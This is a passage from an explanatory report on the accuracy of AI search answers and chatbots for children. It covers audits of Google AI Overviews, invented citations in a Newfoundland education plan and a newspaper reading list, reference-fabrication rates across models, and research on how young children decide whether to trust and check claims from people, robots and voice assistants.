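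Researchers have documented failures at several of these steps. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and found that in 38.8% of them the chatbot had not found relevant enough material. In another 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same topic that reported different facts. When a model found the right page, it nearly always took the right answer from it. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides and traced many errors to websites that were themselves wrong and seemed to have been written partly by AI. Opening the link would not have helped a reader spot these errors, because the page contained them too.

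An AI answer can also link to the wrong source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an answer in which Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer.

The best estimate of how often this happens in AI Overviews comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, without a user account, and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the page, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, though a few of these may have been in a part of the page that their software missed. Claims were about as likely to match a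 less credible source as a credible one.

Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, or about 7,600 of them, and contained an average of roughly 13 claims each. With 11% of claims unsupported, the average Overview had more than one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues also found that an Overview appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions but for fewer than 10% of the others, so a child who types a whole question is much more likely to get one than an adult who types two keywords.

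At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Overviews with questions from SimpleQA. According to The Decoder, about nine in ten answers were correct in February 2026, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% the previous October. The 56% figure looks much worse than Xu and colleagues' result, but Oumi counted whole answers, while Xu and colleagues counted single claims. If an average Overview contains more than one unsupported claim, it is unsurprising that over half of the answers have at least one. Google responded that Oumi's study had "serious holes".

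Most of Oumi's unsupported answers were true, so believing them would not harm a child, but they make checking harder. A pupil who opens the link and does not find the claim cannot tell whether the answer is false or the link is wrong, and may stop opening links after a few such searches. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

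### What kind of pages the answers cite

Common Sense Media found that 29% of the citations it audited led to platforms where users post their own material, such as Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and forums. It rated only 30% as high quality, a category covering government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research. Answers averaged 7.71 citations, so a typical one had about two high-quality sources and two user-generated ones. Google displayed all of them in the same format. On a traditional results page, the web address and the look of the site may help a child recognize a forum, but the uniform format removes most of that help.

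The platform is only a rough guide to quality, since a museum may post its videos on YouTube. The audit also covered only about 270 answers, roughly a tenth of the total, based on 7.71 citations per answer. Common Sense Media gives no matching percentages for the ordinary links below the summary, so its figures are not evidence that a child would find better sources by scrolling down to them.

Research on that comparison is divided. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Overviews on medical questions, cites earlier work that found Overviews used more user-generated content than traditional results did. Xu and colleagues, who used a finer credibility scale than some earlier researchers, found that the sites cited in Overviews were on average more credible than those on the first page of results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. Google's sources may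 therefore be no worse than before, and the stronger complaint is that the way it presents them gives children less help in telling them apart.

### Tests of news and voting answers

No other large audit discussed here used children's accounts, but tests designed with adults in mind give some idea of whether the Common Sense Media figures are plausible. For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

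That is far worse than anything Common Sense Media found on ordinary questions, but a significant issue could be missing context, an opinion presented as fact, or a missing source. Only 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, close to the quarter of news answers that were less than fully accurate in the children's audit. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, largely because 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues. The other three assistants were all below 25%.

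The design may have made the assistants look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few people do, and the broadcasters were judging how AI companies had treated their own journalism. Results also depended heavily on how difficult the question was. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

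The EBU and BBC do not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure is probably out of date, since the share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one. The closest to a newer version is the work of Suzgun and colleagues, in which the best four systems got more than 90% of multiple-choice news questions right. But scores fell by an average of 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, as they do for a child.

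An October 2026 test of voting information is closer to the Google audit because it included AI Overview and AI Mode as well as five chatbots. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

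Claude and Copilot also produced three quarters of the clear errors in the test, and the other five products together produced the rest, so Google's search features did comparatively well. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

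### Google's reply

Common Sense Media used its results to advise primary schools to keep pupils off Google Search. But Google told Grabenstein that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses in the report, and described the prompts as "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that do not reflect how people use Search.

The first objection is weak when applied to single answers. If the same search often produces a different answer, Google's failure to reproduce the invented court ruling does not show that AI Overview never produced it. Google had also seen a draft before publication and told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, so later searches would not have been a fair repeat. The objection is stronger when applied to rates, because anyone with the full list of prompts could run them many times and compare the percentages. That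 is difficult for outsiders because the published report contains selected examples and screenshots rather than the full list. Google told Klein that its own tests had produced better answers, but the coverage gives no figures from them.

The second objection is partly right. False-premise questions are deliberately contrived, and the researchers wrote prompts in the style of children instead of sampling children's actual searches, so the results cannot give an error rate for an average child. But asking who tops a music chart does not seem contrived. Google's complaint about ambiguity seems to concern mainly the mental-health prompts, since the company told Klein that assuming a user was in crisis could be harmful. The voting test also found errors, and its prompts came word for word from Google's own autocomplete suggestions.

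The audit's funding is another reason for caution. The Common Sense Media institute that carried it out takes money from industry and philanthropy, and Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* names Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation as funders. Both have ties to products that compete with Google's, and Google does not currently fund the institute. Common Sense Media says funders have no role in its tests or scores, and it has published critical reviews of ChatGPT and Claude. A bias against Google would most likely affect the choice of prompts and the severity of the ratings. It is less likely to have distorted the results on known-answer questions, where AI Overview's 85 to 90% is close to the nine in ten that Oumi found with different questions.

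## Invented references in an education report and a summer reading list

The links in Google's AI answers lead to real pages, but a reference that a chatbot writes without searching the web may be invented. Such references have misled adults as well as pupils. In 2025, a Canadian government report on education cited works that do not exist, and two large American newspapers recommended novels that nobody had written. Adults made both mistakes in professional work, so neither case is evidence of how children behave. But the newspaper writer asked a chatbot for books and copied down the answer, which a pupil with a reading list might also do.

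### The Education Accord

On 28 August 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador, a province in eastern Canada, released a ten-year plan for its schools, colleges and university. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) names Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, both professors of education, as the leaders of the work. The plan took 18 months, cost more than $755,000 and contained 110 recommendations and about 450 citations. One recommendation was to teach pupils and teachers about AI, including its ethics.

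Two weeks later the broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the cited works did not exist. *Canada* (Price, 2025), a digest of the story for librarians, describes how Sarah Martin, a political scientist at the province's Memorial University, spent days going through the document and found several references she could not trace. One false reference was to *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from Canada's National Film Board, which had made no such film. The same reference appears word for word in a University of Victoria style guide, which warns on its first page that many of its examples are fictitious. So this reference was copied, either by a model or by a person who mistook the template for a real source.

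The province's politicians and the plan's leaders gave conflicting accounts of AI's role. According to the local radio station VOCM (2025), the education minister, Bernard Davis, told reporters that AI had played no part and that it was "preposterous" to think anyone would ask it for a whole accord with 450 citations. That argument is weak because someone who only asked a chatbot to fill gaps in the bibliography could have ended up with the same false references. Burke and Goodnough first told VOCM that the errors arose during final editing and formatting, and later said they could only assume this had happened within the government.

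The best evidence that AI was involved is a statement from the education department. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* quotes the department as regretting "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI". The statement does not identify the program, who used it or at what stage, and these details are still unknown. When it was issued, the department had a new minister, whose party had been in opposition when the report came out, so he had little to lose by admitting the mistake.

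Davis also said that the false references had not affected the recommendations. James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial who checked the document, thought they mattered more. He told The Independent, for *PCs 'not prioritizing' review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*, that some key statements relied on a single false reference, so deleting it would leave them with no evidence.

The government took the report offline and hired an editing firm to review every reference. In October 2025 the department expected to finish the corrected version within weeks, but by the end of November it promised it for the new year. The province also began requiring suppliers to declare any use of AI, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. It made this change because of a second case, in which the consulting firm Deloitte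 had admitted that AI was responsible for false citations in a $1.6 million health report.

### The summer reading list

"Heat Index" was a 56-page guide to summer activities that the Philadelphia Inquirer printed on 15 May 2025 and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. Both papers got it from King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with comics, puzzles and articles. The guide's reading list recommended 15 books, but the first ten were made up and credited to real novelists. CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist* lists all ten, including *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende, *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir and *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. The last five were real but old books, such as *Bonjour Tristesse*, which came out in 1954.

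At least three of the false entries used the title of a real book by another author. The list credited Maggie O'Farrell with *Migrations*, a novel by Charlotte McConaghy, and Brit Bennett with *Hurricane Season*, which is by Fernanda Melchor. It also presented *The Longest Day*, Cornelius Ryan's history of D-Day, as a novel by Rumaan Alam. Anyone who searched for those titles alone would have found a real book and might have stopped checking.

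Writers and podcasters who saw the printed section spread it on social media on 20 May, five days after it first appeared. The news site 404 Media then traced it to a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, who admitted using AI. In a Washington Post interview included in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, Buscaglia said he had thought about looking at Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews, or ringing local bookshops, but asked a chatbot instead. He thought it was either ChatGPT or Claude but could not remember which. His admission makes AI's part much clearer here than in the Accord.

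404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a spokesman for the newspaper's owner as saying that no one there had reviewed the section either. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, and both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions. The Sun-Times also promised to label material it buys from outside and hold it to newsroom standards, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*.

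Librarians have to deal with lists like this when readers ask for the books. The title might be slightly wrong or the book might be too new for the catalogue, and staff have to rule out both before they can tell a reader that the book doesn't exist. Kelly Jensen, a former librarian who edits the website Book Riot, blamed the episode on the loss of trained staff. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* quotes her as calling it "the future of book recommendations when libraries are defunded and dismantled." That is an opinion about library funding, but Buscaglia did skip the step at which a bookseller could have stopped him.

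An editor who looked up two of the reading list's 15 titles at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one invented title. The Accord's false references were much harder to find, because there were only 15 among 450. Someone who checked ten at random would have had a 29% chance of finding one, and would have needed to check about 80 to raise that chance to 95%. A pupil's bibliography is usually short enough to check completely.

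### Why a false reference looks normal

A reference usually has an author, a title, a publisher or journal, and a year, and each part follows a pattern that a model learns easily. Suppose ten scientists have published ten articles about otters between them, in five journals over 20 years. The names, titles, journals and years can be combined in 10,000 ways (10 × 10 × 5 × 20). All of these look like proper references, but only ten are real. To get one right, the model has to reproduce the parts that belong together, and the training text may rarely repeat that combination.

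The invented novels worked the same way. CBS News quotes the blurb for *Tidewater Dreams*, the novel attributed to Allende, which promised a family saga with magical realism, the kind of book she is famous for. The list credited Weir, who writes science-heavy thrillers, with a thriller about a programmer.

Researchers noticed how convincing these combinations are soon after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, Gravel and colleagues found that 95% of ChatGPT's invented medical references named authors who had published relevant work. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that the invented references in their sample always named a real journal. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that they also found links in 18% of the invented references, compared with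 5% of the real ones. Pupils could not have relied on a link to show that a reference in that sample was real.

Even people who know a subject can publish faulty references. Three editors of an education journal wrote an editorial on academic freedom in which at least nine of the 31 references were faulty or did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written. Nobody has established whether AI produced the faulty references.

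### How often chatbots invent references

The widest recent comparison is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), from September. The results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Replies with an invented reference | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | Under 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.6% | Under 3% |
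| gpt-oss, two versions | 78.6% and 89.2% | Under 3% |

OpenAI lets anyone download the gpt-oss models. Paying for a model did not guarantee accuracy, since ten of the 15 commercial models invented references more often than DeepSeek-R1, which is free to download. Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate in the table only because it declined to answer so often. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented, so a pupil who got an answer from it was worse off than one who had asked Sonnet 4.5.

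Citing a real work with wrong details is a separate problem from inventing one, and often a bigger one. About 77% of Sonnet 4.5's replies named a work that the researchers could verify, but only 20% were right in every detail. The other 57% named a real work but got something wrong, often the authors. Opus 4.6 named real works about as often and got every detail right in 55% of its replies.

Physics researchers found the same pattern when they checked 641 references from mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that only 3% were invented, but 64% had wrong details and 33% were entirely correct. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches at length before answering, invented none. Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested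 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical questions. All three got details wrong, while complete inventions were fairly rare and came only from Claude.

The evidence that web search solves the problem is mixed. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, whose rates of invalid citations ran from 14% to 95%, and found that turning on search had no consistent effect. The good result for Deep Research suggests that looking up each work before listing it matters more than being able to search.

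Asking for fewer references may help avoid invented ones. In a test on heart medicine, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were invented, all of them after the eleventh entry. Nine of the ten invented references came from one new, broad topic, so the subject may have mattered as much as the length.

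All of these tests used academic articles, mostly in medicine. The rates could be quite different for children's books about otters, which are fewer and less thoroughly indexed but more widely advertised.

### Tracing a reference

Suppose a 12-year-old is writing about sea otters. A chatbot tells her that a sea otter eats half its own weight in food every day, and gives as its source "The Feeding Habits of Sea Otters" by Helen Marsh, in a 2014 issue of a wildlife magazine. (The article and its author are imaginary.)

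She first searches for the exact title in quotation marks, which tells the search engine to look for those words in that order. She finds nothing. The title may be wholly invented, but the work could also be real and its title wrong. Of the physics references with wrong details that the researchers could check field by field, nearly half had the wrong title. *AI misuse of retracted literature* likewise found that ChatGPT's false titles were shortened or altered versions of real ones. So she tries again without the quotation marks, adds the author's surname, and finds a mention of "What Sea Otters Eat" by Helen Marsh.

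A search result does not prove that a work exists either. A search for *Schoolyard Games* could have led to the style guide, and a search for *Tidewater Dreams* now brings up news stories about the mistake. She has to read the result to see what kind of page it is. She should also skip any AI summary at the top, because it may repeat the chatbot's mistake.

Next she looks at the magazine's own list of contents for 2014. This check catches the typical fake, which names a real journal but an article it never published. Here the list includes "What Sea Otters Eat", so the article exists and the chatbot got the title wrong. For a book, she would check that the author and title appear together in a library catalogue, which would have exposed O'Farrell's *Migrations*. A book missing from a small library's catalogue may still exist, because the library owns few books, but a librarian can search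 many libraries' catalogues at once.

Then she opens the article and checks that it is the one she was looking for, because a working link can lead to the wrong paper. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had ChatGPT write reviews of mental health research, and 64% of the links it attached to invented references led to real papers on unrelated topics, according to Tech.co's *Study*. If the article is behind a paywall, she may be able to read only a summary, but a librarian may be able to get her the rest.

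Finally, she searches the article for "weight" to find the passage that supports the claim, and reads that an adult sea otter eats about a quarter of its weight each day. The chatbot's figure is twice that. The earlier steps could not have caught this error, because the article and its author are real and the link works. This kind of mistake is common. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that when researchers had GPT draft updates to cancer guidelines, they found 12 invented studies and 15 cases in which it had taken the wrong data from a study.

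If she had found no such passage, she could not have used the article as evidence, even if the claim was true. Finding one would show only that the article supports the claim. She would still need to look at other sources to judge whether its author is worth believing.

A teacher who cannot check every reference could ask pupils to copy out the sentence that supports their point and give its page number. This makes it harder to hand in a reference without opening the work, but a chatbot can invent a quotation too, so the teacher would still need to look up a few of the sentences. An article on hammocks in "Heat Index" quoted the author Brianna Madia from a 2023 magazine interview that nobody could find.

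## How young children decide whether to check a claim

Tracing a reference takes several searches, and a child is unlikely to start unless something makes the answer seem doubtful. Few researchers have studied what makes young children doubt a chatbot, but many have studied how children judge people, robots and voice assistants. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested how much evidence 122 children aged 4 to 7 looked for before they accepted a new claim. Children looked for more evidence when they had just heard false statements. The experiments used a simple game and no AI.

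### The zorpie game

Sixty children aged 4 to 6 played the first version on a touchscreen computer:

1. The child heard a statement from an e-book about animals, such as "Zebras have black and white stripes", and saw a picture of the animal.
2. The child pressed a green button if the statement was right or a red one if it was wrong. After two practice statements, the child judged ten more without being told the answers.
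3. Half of the children heard only true statements. The other half heard four false ones among the 12, for example that zebras have red and green stripes. Both groups saw the same pictures, which always showed the animal as it really is.
4. The next chapter introduced imaginary aliens, the zorpies. The child heard that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and saw 20 zorpies wearing dark glasses.
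5. The child tapped a zorpie to take off its glasses, and could then accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie. Every zorpie had three eyes.

Children who had heard only true animal facts checked an average of 2.17 zorpies before deciding, while those who had heard some false facts checked 6.63. The false facts made some children extremely thorough and most of the others slightly more careful. Several children in the second group checked all or nearly all of the 20 zorpies, so the averages exaggerate the typical difference. When every child in one group is compared with every child in the other, the median difference is only about one zorpie, with a 95% confidence interval of one to two.

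In the second version, 62 children aged 4 to 7 saw what looked like search results, each with its own voice and style of picture. Depending on the group, 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the animal facts were false. Children checked more zorpies as this share rose, even though no single speaker had made all the mistakes. The evidence for this gradual rise is weaker than for the first result, because each group had only 12 or 13 children and a trend at least this strong would appear about 4% of the time even if the false facts had no effect (p = 0.041).

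Age made a difference in the second version but not in the first, which had no 7-year-olds. Older children checked more overall and responded more strongly to the share of false facts. Some children checked very few zorpies even after hearing mostly false facts. Orticio and colleagues suggest that these children may have been so sceptical that they did not expect the zorpies to give accurate information either.

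The claim about zorpies was true, so the researchers ran a simulation to estimate how often children would have caught a false one. They took the number of zorpies each child in the first version had checked and calculated how often that child would have found a counterexample if 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the zorpies had not had three eyes. For example, if two of the 20 zorpies were different, a child who checked two would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 18/20 × 17/19), and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. In all four simulations, the children who had heard false facts did better. This follows almost automatically because they had checked more zorpies, so the simulation shows how much extra checking could help but is not further evidence about children.

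### Whether sheltering children makes them less sceptical

Orticio and colleagues infer that removing false information from children's surroundings may dampen their natural scepticism. In Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles*, Orticio argues that "oversanitizing" what children see may be a mistake. The children who heard only true facts did check the least, but the experiments had no group that went straight to the zorpies without hearing any animal facts. Those children might also have checked about two zorpies, which would mean that the groups differed only because false facts made children more careful.

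Habit could also explain part of the result. A child who had heard only true facts had just pressed the green button up to 12 times in a row, and may have pressed it again for the zorpies without thinking much about whether the e-book was reliable. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, which makes it easier for a chance result to look convincing.

Even if hearing true statements for a few minutes makes children less likely to check claims, years of carefully selected books and videos may affect them differently. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that it is not yet known whether the effects last or extend to other subjects. The experiments are good evidence that children who notice mistakes do more checking soon afterwards. The argument against sheltered media is plausible, but the experiments barely test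 it.

### How a fabricated answer differs from the game

The false animal facts were easy to recognise. Children who heard a mixture of true and false facts judged an average of 8.43 out of 10 correctly, and the picture contradicted every false one. A child who reads about an invented otter book has no such picture. Orticio and colleagues expect that errors children cannot detect will probably not affect their later checking. So a child who has read five fabrications without noticing any may be no more careful than one who has read only true answers.

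Children could check a zorpie with one tap and get a definite answer, and the 20 zorpies were the only evidence. To check a chatbot's answer, they would have to find and read another page, which may be hard to understand or contain the same mistake. A child who is willing to tap seven zorpies may not be willing to do that.

The zorpie claim was true, so careful and hasty children nearly all reached the same correct answer. With a fabrication, a child who checks has to reject something that sounded reasonable, and the game did not test whether children can do this.

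The game also made every child check at least one zorpie, so it measured how long children kept checking rather than whether they would have started on their own. Children who had heard only true facts made just over one voluntary check on average. A child using a chatbot can skip checking altogether, as most of the children in Ofcom's interviews did.

An adult can make some errors easier for a child to notice. In Scientific American's *Kids See a Lot More Misinformation Than We Think*, Orticio advises parents to comment aloud when they see a suspicious AI summary, and to compare it with other sources while the child watches. This advice fits the zorpie results, because it shows the child that the source makes mistakes, but the experiments did not test the advice itself. Orticio and colleagues also think that teaching children where to find evidence may be more useful than making them more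 sceptical.

### Selective trust in people and machines

The zorpie game builds on research into selective trust, which means believing some informants more than others. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard test. A child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The two people then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Preschool children tend to accept the name from the person who was right before.

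Young children also keep track of whether machines are right. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of just over 4, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children accepted new words from accurate machines and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the humans, even those who had been wrong. A 4-year-old may therefore stop believing a machine sooner than a person after noticing the same mistake.

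This leniency towards people seems to fade with age. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, studied 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. The younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, but the older ones treated the two alike. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, similarly found that 3-year-olds hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds put accuracy first.

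Even very young children do not trust people unconditionally, though. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (2025) reports an experiment in which children aged 3 to 6 were less willing to leave with a stranger whose information was inaccurate. The effect was greater in 5- and 6-year-olds. This conflicts with what Geng and colleagues found about humans, but children may be more careful here because leaving with a stranger is much riskier than accepting a new word.

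Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, measured how quickly trust falls. They asked 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults to guess the names of eight unfamiliar objects from three options each. Before each guess, a robot or a human on video suggested a name, which was right for the first four objects and wrong for the last four. After each guess, a bell or buzzer signalled whether it was correct.

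About 61% of the children followed the first suggestion, whether it came from the robot or the human, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. After one wrong suggestion, between 57% and 68% still followed the next, depending on how the partner reacted to its mistake. After two, 25% to 43% did in most versions of the game. Children gave up on a bad partner fairly quickly, but a buzzer sounded after each mistake, whereas a child who believes a fabricated answer may never find out that it was wrong.

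The older children in the game were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults. Flanagan and colleagues suggest this is because children starting school take learning new words more seriously, whereas adults already have most of the knowledge they need.

Older children were also more willing to keep following a robot that apologised than a human who did. This might matter for chatbots, which often apologise when a user points out a mistake. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the estimate was very imprecise, ranging from slightly higher odds of following the robot to ten times higher.

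### Whom children choose to ask

Children may prefer a machine before they have any evidence that it is accurate. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged 4 to 6 whom they would ask about things like how fish breathe underwater. In one experiment, the children chose between the voice assistant they knew best and another child. In the other, they chose between the assistant and a teacher. More children chose the assistant in both.

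The researchers then gave the children two explanations and asked which they preferred. One described how something works, for example that a light comes on because the circuit is complete and electricity can flow. The other was circular, for example that the lights come on because someone turned on the switch and it gives us light. Children usually preferred the explanation attributed to the assistant, and tended to rate its explanations as good even when they were circular.

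Haber and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that children often ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. In the experiment with the teacher, children were more likely to side mostly with the assistant when it gave the better explanations. When the teacher gave the better ones, children split about evenly over who was better at answering science questions. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because it was a familiar device while the teacher was only a picture. The circular explanations were unhelpful rather than false, so the experiments cannot show whether children would have accepted a fabrication.

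Studies disagree about how the preference changes with age. Haber and colleagues found that 6-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than 4-year-olds did. But *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese 6-year-olds preferred a smart speaker to a woman on video more strongly than younger children did, and adults preferred it more strongly still. Perhaps children who have started school see a teacher as more of an expert than an unknown woman. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, with children aged 3 to 5, the preference for the speaker disappeared when it gave inaccurate answers, although 3-year-olds were less sensitive to accuracy.

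Whom children choose to ask also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found that children were less keen to ask the speaker about social customs than about the names of objects. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would ask about their own health. Children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, and an ordinary grown-up 60% of the time. Some of them explained that they felt comfortable with a particular person. That comfort matters less for a question about fish, which may explain why these results differ from the preference for voice assistants.

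There is very little evidence on whether children of this age notice a chatbot's mistakes. Bakhtiari and Girouard, in *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, showed 7- to 14-year-olds statements from pairs of adults, doctors or chatbots and asked which of the two had made an error. Younger children found fewer errors. These are early results from 149 of a planned 288 children, and the summary describes the errors as grammatical, so the age difference may reflect reading ability more than skill at spotting false facts.

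### When a wrong answer sounds confident

Fabricated answers usually sound as confident as true ones, so it matters how much weight children give to confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women making conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Children who knew nothing else about the women sided with the confident one 59% of the time.

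Other children had first heard the confident woman make obvious mistakes about familiar animals, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right. These children sided with the confident woman only 40% of the time. The younger half chose her 49% of the time, but the older half, all over 5, chose her only 32%. So at around 5, children begin to give more weight to a speaker's past mistakes than to her confidence, provided they have noticed the mistakes.

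Children seem to find it harder to judge whether a speaker's confidence is justified. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when she was right, so she was better calibrated. Adults later believed the better-calibrated witness unless another task distracted them, but 5- and 6-year-olds believed the one who was always confident. If children respond to chatbots in the same way, they could trust one that always sounds certain over one whose answers indicate uncertainty when appropriate, even if the two are right equally often.

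Children also seem to want the chatbots they design to sound confident. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils built chatbots and set how confident the chatbots sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. The average setting was 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. But each age group attended a different kind of workshop, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

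Some of the middle-school pupils (aged 10 to 13) deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers. One pupil called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, although one was meant to give wrong answers. A child who says in a survey that a chatbot is trustworthy may likewise mean that it works as intended, not that its answers are true.

### Maths answers from a robot

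In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues (2024) tested children on real mistakes by a language model. They first gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 29 questions from the Year 3 maths curriculum, and it got 13 at least partly wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on sums like these. In 2023 the researchers took a robot called Pepper to a primary school in Hatfield, England, where 77 pupils aged roughly 7 to 11 took part.

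For each of 20 questions, the pupil wrote down an answer, heard the robot give the model's answer and explanation, and rated the robot's answer on a row of five faces. About half of the robot's answers were wrong or partly wrong. After each of those answers, the robot apologised and gave the correct one, so pupils soon learned that it made mistakes.

Pupils recognised 72% of the fully wrong answers and 76.5% of the correct ones. How well they did depended heavily on whether they had got the sum right themselves:

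| Pupil's own answer | Rejected the robot's wrong answers | Rejected the robot's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Pupils who had the right answer could compare it with the robot's, and they seldom rejected the robot's when it was correct. Pupils who had got the sum wrong rejected many of the robot's answers, both right and wrong, probably because the answers differed from their own. These pupils made nearly half of the rejections of wrong answers, so the 72% overstates how often pupils knew what the mistake was.

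The results support the idea that missing knowledge makes errors harder to catch, but pupils who knew the right answer did not always reject a wrong one. In 23 of the 217 cases in which the pupil was right and the robot was wrong, the pupil still accepted the robot's answer, and in another 18 the pupil was undecided. These pupils may have lost confidence in their own answer or not compared it with the robot's. Helal and colleagues did not test adults, so the results do not show whether adults would have done this less often.

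The task was probably easier in the classroom than it would be with a chatbot at home, because pupils had to work out their own answer first and sat in groups of up to 20, where they could notice each other's reactions. School year made no clear difference, but all the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum, so older pupils had no chance to show what they knew on harder material.

Pupils found it harder to judge answers that were only partly right, most of which had the correct result but a faulty explanation. Even when their own answer was right, pupils rated 62% of these partly right answers as correct. Some may have judged only the result, which seemed to be the task. But a pupil who uses a chatbot to check finished homework may do the same, and so accept a faulty explanation because the result is correct.

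## Fourteen-year-olds judging ChatGPT's answers in science

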